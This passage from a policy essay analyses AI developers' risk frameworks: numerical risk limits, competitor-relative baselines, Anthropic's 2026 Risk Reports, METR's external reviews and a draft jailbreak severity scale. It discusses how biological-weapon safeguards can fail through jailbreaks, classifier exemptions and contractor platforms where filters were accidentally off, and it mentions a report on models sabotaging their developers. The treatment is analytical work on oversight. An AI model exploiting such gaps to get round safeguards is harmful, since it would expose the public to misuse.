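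METR also wrote the November version with California's SB 53 in mind, and quotes the law in footnotes. The law requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it approaches tasks including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, reviewing whether they are adequate before deployment, using outside assessors and protecting the weights. None of the provisions METR quotes requires the developer to state an acceptable probability of harm or describe the attackers it expects. Californians can read the full framework, while Europeans may see only a summary. However, the EU regulator receives a much fuller account of each model.

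### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries do have numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues collect figures from aviation and nuclear power, which appear in the table alongside the example from METR's August draft.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
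| UK nuclear power | Death | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per plant-year |
| AI, METR's August example | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 10% per year |

Nobody could simply copy one of the older limits into an AI policy. An annual risk of death of one in a million sounds small for an individual, but if all eight billion people faced it, about 8,000 would be expected to die each year. Regulators would also have to decide what the limit applies to. If each of ten models is allowed an independent 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 10% a year.

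The more useful lesson from US aviation is that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. An AI developer knows its model best, but it profits from the release, while most of the people a pandemic would kill have no say in the decision. One standard method for setting a limit starts from how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. That makes sense for risks to a company's investments but not for risks to other people's lives. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to consult the public, for example through panels drawn from different groups. These consultations could inform a regulator's limit.

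The British nuclear figures also offer a possible way to avoid treating a limit as a target. Between the two limits, risk-management standards call for an operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator that meets the upper limit must still show that further improvements would be impractical. If a similar rule had applied to GPT-5, OpenAI would have had to explain why it couldn't reasonably wait until it had repaired the known jailbreak.

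### Whether a number helps with rare catastrophes

A numerical limit would let a regulator compare developers and add up the risk from several models. It would also connect safeguards to harm. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability thresholds are only a proxy for risk and often ignore outside conditions, such as how many attackers there are and what they want. If the number of would-be attackers doubled, a model's expected harm could double without any change in its capability tier.

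The main difficulty is checking whether a company has met the limit. If the limit were one AI-enabled catastrophe per century, it would take about 300 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below the limit. Developers replace their models within months, so they can't test a model by waiting for events.

Aviation has a similar problem, since confirming a rate of one in a billion per hour in the same way would take about three billion flight-hours. Engineers in such industries instead break an accident into smaller failures that they can study. Nuclear analysts, for example, trace an accident back to its possible causes and follow each cause forward to its possible outcomes. AI developers can use this method too, but red-teaming results go out of date faster than data on valve failures because attackers look for new jailbreaks.

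Ziosi and colleagues also worry about false precision, especially when people use numbers to compare very different risks. A single score for biological risk might combine a novice copying a known pathogen with an expert improving one, although the two need different safeguards.

A regulator could still set a numerical limit and let developers use a range of estimates to show that a model meets it. If the range extended well above the limit, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards or find better evidence. The developer would then bear the burden of uncertainty, which a promise to keep risk "acceptable" leaves with the public.

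### When competitors move the baseline

A clear limit can still change in meaning if it depends on what other companies do. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) contrast marginal risk, which is measured against a baseline, with absolute risk, the total amount. They think marginal risk is often a sensible measure but object to using competitors' models as the baseline. At least six companies explicitly or implicitly referred to this idea in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

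Anthropic loosened its position over time. In 2023 it said it would relax its restrictions in response to another developer only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government. From October 2024 it said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

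OpenAI set the most detailed conditions for lowering its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

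There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If terrorists can already get the same help elsewhere, an expensive safeguard may cost a company customers without making anyone safer. But Williams and colleagues show how much has to be true for this to work:

- Attackers must know about the riskier model. They may only know the more famous one.
- They must be able to switch to it easily. An open model that requires its own hardware may be harder to use than a chatbot.
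- They must gain nothing by using both models. In practice, each may be good at a different part of the task.

A company would also need to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Companies struggle to answer these questions even about their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and competitors have reasons to keep their safeguards secret. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation therefore restrains the company if it takes the demand seriously.

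OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor is a weaker restraint, because it ties the minimum to the least careful developer. If a competitor's safeguards stopped half of all attacks, OpenAI could lower its own from 99% to 51% and still keep this promise, though it would also have to meet the other conditions. By contrast, the GAMAB principle used by European transport regulators requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for later systems.

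Standards can also slip even if no company is reckless. Suppose every developer may release a model that raises the current total risk by up to 10%. If each release adds the full 10%, the total is about 2.6 times the original after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty, although no company has broken the rule. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and note that the Frontier Model Forum has warned of similar "risk creep".

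If society had a fixed limit on total risk, a competitor's dangerous release would use up part of it, and other companies would have to be more careful. But when a company measures its risk against that competitor's, the release allows it to be less careful. A risk that was unacceptable last month can become acceptable even if the company's model, safeguards and test results have not changed.

Companies may also overestimate how far a competitor's conduct protects them legally. Williams and colleagues compare their position to that of asbestos mine operators whose worker develops cancer after working at five mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable. A company that had recognised a danger and then weakened its safeguards would also struggle to claim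 that the harm was unforeseeable.

The EU Code only partly settles whether signatories may use competitors as a baseline. It exempts a model from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. Williams and colleagues find the Code less clear about safeguards against misuse. The ambiguity is more striking because one of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair for the Code.

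The Code allows lighter checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model in detail and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable, which should rule out a careless competitor's product. But a model released before 10 July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, and Claude Opus 4 meets that date condition. New flagship models are usually too capable to benefit from the comparison, but a company could use it to release a smaller model without outside evaluators or a public summary.

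## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's review

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version on 24 February 2026. The new policy requires regular Risk Reports, which replace the May 2025 safeguards report and cover all of the company's models instead of one. The policy also withdraws Anthropic's earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did.

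### What a Risk Report must contain

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all publicly released models and any internal model that could add significant risk. The August 2026 report, for example, discusses "Model 2", which the company has no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

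The report must describe the threat models, the evidence about what each AI model can do, and the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must also analyse the "remaining absolute risk" (its term for residual risk) from each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

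This is an improvement on 2025, when readers had to work out for themselves how the test results supported the conclusion. But the policy doesn't say how much remaining risk would be too much. Anthropic also doesn't have to finish a Risk Report before a release. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, the company publishes a discussion of how the model changes the analysis.

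### What Anthropic stopped promising

For each capability threshold, the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

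For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's plan for itself is close to its recommendation for developers. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it activated for Claude Opus 4, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it. Outsiders could check the promise about classifiers by repeating the old red-teaming. However, if the model has improved, a classifier that fails as often as it did in 2025 will let through answers that are more useful to an attacker.

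The gap between what Anthropic thinks safety would require and what it promises to do is wider for novel weapons. It thinks that even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to reliably jailbreak a model that could help create such weapons, and that developers would probably need security at about RAND's fourth level. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet either standard. It plans to extend its existing protections to more topics and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

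Anthropic still makes two conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument for safety. If all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments for safety, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic uses "highly capable" for models that could dramatically speed up research, and for now it tests this only for AI research, so a model that was dangerous only in biology wouldn't trigger either promise.

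The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the list omits what he considers the most likely situation, a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. He also objects that nothing in the policy prevents Anthropic from releasing a finished model, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own arguments: "They decide what is a good argument." He cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's view that the experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations, at least while it is ahead.

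Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defends the change. According to Mowshowitz, he thinks the new policy still pushes the company to improve its safeguards, tests practices that others could adopt, and helps build a shared understanding of the risks. He also thinks it helps that a Risk Report can't block a release. This is plausible, since he had earlier said the old policy created pressure to declare models safe. Staff can write more candidly about a danger if doing so won't stop a launch, but the policy then relies on someone else to act on what they write.

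Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Some critics had expected the company never to slow down without a binding promise, and the pause shows that it could. With such a promise, though, outsiders would have known in advance what would make it stop.

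### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". In May 2025, the company said only that it had put significant obstacles in attackers' way. The new report also specifies the baseline. Anthropic believes the rating for known weapons applies both to the risk its models add to that from other developers' models and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

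Anthropic's policy page says that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the February report attaches no probability to either rating. It does cite *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the study estimates that this chance might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

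The report doesn't state a risk tolerance either. Anthropic concludes that it has made a strong enough case that small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. An increase from 0.15% to 1.0% would presumably be significant, but readers can't tell whether an increase to 0.2% would be.

The assumed attackers for known weapons are much the same as in 2025, while those for novel weapons are moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing. The public text still doesn't specify the attackers' budget, number of accounts or skill at jailbreaking. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't easily translate test scores into real-world risk, partly because it is uncertain about attackers' characteristics and skills.

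The report is most useful for checking the May 2025 forecast that effective public jailbreaks would be available on 10% to 20% of days or fewer, which is at most roughly 18 to 36 days over six months. Anthropic knew of no days when one was available. It had learned of private jailbreaks through its bug bounty and from outside red-teamers. It had fixed all but the most recent, but wrote that the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped" and didn't say how long the fixes took.

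Anthropic would be more likely to miss a private jailbreak than a public one. It admits that when its contractors find none for sale, there may be none, or the contractors may have failed to get into the right forums. The 2025 report had presented reviewing past conversations as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in use, but Anthropic has since given this less priority because it didn't find the results actionable enough. The bounty is now larger, at up to $45,000, and attracts more than 100 active participants a month.

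It has also become clearer how many people can avoid the classifiers without a jailbreak. One life sciences company can exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other users have exemptions. Government staff with security clearances can use a separate version without the classifiers. Anthropic considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit an exemption. The 2025 report discussed this risk only in general terms, and these numbers would help an outsider estimate it.

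Anthropic lists eight ways to get the model's help, one more than in 2025, and redacts the seventh entirely. Public safety may justify the redaction, but readers can't judge whether the list is complete.

The report also gives results from the trial in which novices had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It runs such trials only on weaker models, to decide whether they need the stricter protections. That is a sensible way to choose protections, but it means the estimate of remaining risk relies on a trial of a model released nine months earlier.

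### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the period to 15 July. According to a news summary carried by the brokerage Webull, it rates the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons. The rating for known weapons rose from "very low", and Anthropic changed its February rating to low as well.

The main reason was that, by mistake, the biological classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Many of the vendors that hired these people couldn't have screened out even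 the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

Anthropic then had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about.

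An attacker who got a job with one of these vendors wouldn't have needed a jailbreak, stolen weights or a vetted exemption. None of the seven routes Anthropic published in February covers this case. Anthropic now says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This supports Collman and colleagues' point that a company can deal with every threat on its list and still underestimate the total risk. The published list also made the error easier to see, and the rating gave Anthropic something to correct.

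For novel weapons, the August report includes numbers, which Mowshowitz sets out and criticises in his *Anthropic Risk Report* review. Anthropic breaks a catastrophe into three steps:

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| A given group tries to develop an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon | 1–10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1–10% |
| Someone uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5–20% |

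Multiplying the estimates for the three steps gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these estimates would give for ten groups.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. He also argues that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. This objection is important because the range describes how likely a catastrophe is, and readers still need to know how much of that risk comes from Claude. Even so, the figures let him say which step he disagrees with, and a rating of "low" would not have.

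A single risk label can also cover very different levels of expected harm. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which killed roughly 10 million people by the estimates cited in Anthropic's February report. If a novel pathogen killed 100 million, the top of the range would mean 200,000 expected deaths a year and the bottom would mean 500. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

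| | May 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | "Significant obstacles" to misuse | Small teams not "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe | No strict boundary between "low" and "very low" |
| Attackers | Basic technical training, up to a year | Small groups with limited resources, and expert-backed teams for novel weapons | Less-resourced groups for known weapons, well-resourced ones for novel weapons |
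| Residual risk | Forecast of how often public jailbreaks would be available | A rating in words for each type of weapon | Ratings in words, plus a numerical range for a novel-weapon catastrophe |

Anthropic had also changed the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. It previously covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers those that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. A model could therefore have met the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic says the revision better reflects the threat it is worried about. That may be true, but a company hasn't really committed to a limit if it can move the threshold as its models approach it.

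Mowshowitz doubted that the Risk Reports would be worthwhile but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures that it didn't have to reveal. He considers its rating for biological weapons reasonable for now. The disclosures give some support to Karnofsky's argument about candour, although nobody outside the company knows what it left out.

### What METR could check

METR's review of a different part of the February Risk Report is the clearest test of whether outsiders can challenge such a report. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, examines the argument that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development was very low. METR drew on non-public material from the company.

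METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

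METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If ten people in a hypothetical survey all say no, the true share who would say yes could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. If one of the ten never answered, the limit rises to 28%. In this example, the miscount matters much less than the small sample, but a reader of the public report could not have spotted the miscount.

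METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It also recommended a larger survey and other sources of evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined that section of the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July. That threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is specific enough for METR to dispute whether a model had reached it. A dispute about whether attackers had become "significantly more likely" to succeed would be much harder to settle.

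Neither review covered the safeguards against biological misuse. METR's earlier review of Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) didn't either, because that report was about models acting against their developers' wishes.

Other groups have examined parts of the biological case. SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report describes how an outside assessor could judge the risk if given the non-public data and answers to follow-up questions. The UK AI Security Institute has attacked the safeguards directly, and Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that the institute finds new jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's other methods do. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, but someone still has to check whether Anthropic's conclusion allows for such failures.

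A reviewer with the kind of access METR had could ask how long the slow repairs took, how many private jailbreaks testers found, and whether the redacted route changes the conclusion. The policy requires Anthropic to commission such a review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, so biological risk alone doesn't trigger the requirement. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so.

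### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic has also begun to describe more precisely what a jailbreak gives an attacker. In a 2026 post about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale grades a jailbreak on four qualities:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
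- **Breadth:** how many different tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives no capability gain is at level 0, whatever its other qualities.

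The scale covers only cybersecurity, but it separates two attacker skills that the biological safeguard reports tended to conflate. Capability gain depends on the attacker's existing knowledge of the subject, and ease of weaponization depends on the attacker's skill with AI models. A biological version could distinguish between a jailbreak that a novice can copy from a website and one that only a specialist can operate. The February Risk Report already uses the scale's first two qualities informally, since its main concern is jailbreaks that work across a whole field and preserve the model's abilities.

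A jailbreak's severity level doesn't determine its risk, which depends partly on how long attackers can use it. If Anthropic fixes one jailbreak in a day and another of the same severity in two months, attackers have about 60 times as long to use the second. The scale also leaves out the number of attackers and their chances of success, which any estimate of expected harm needs.

Adding up the scores can also hide important differences. If each quality were scored from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that scored 2 on all four would total 8, and so would one that scored 4 for capability gain, 4 for breadth and 0 for the other two. The first might give many people modest help, while the second might give expert-level help to the few who could find and use it. A company would probably want to treat them differently for biological weapons, where one success could kill thousands.

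A jailbreak's severity level also falls as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but it would be rated zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. That makes sense for a flaw that defenders can fix. In biology, the same rule could lower a jailbreak's severity because a competitor had released a dangerous model, even though the total danger had grown.

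Anthropic is also trying to test its safeguards against stronger attackers. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it acknowledges that it may need to stop people more sophisticated than its bug bounty can simulate. It set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. It marked the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties on its biological classifiers. If Anthropic published how long that system takes to find a jailbreak of each severity, readers could judge much better which attackers the safeguards can stop.
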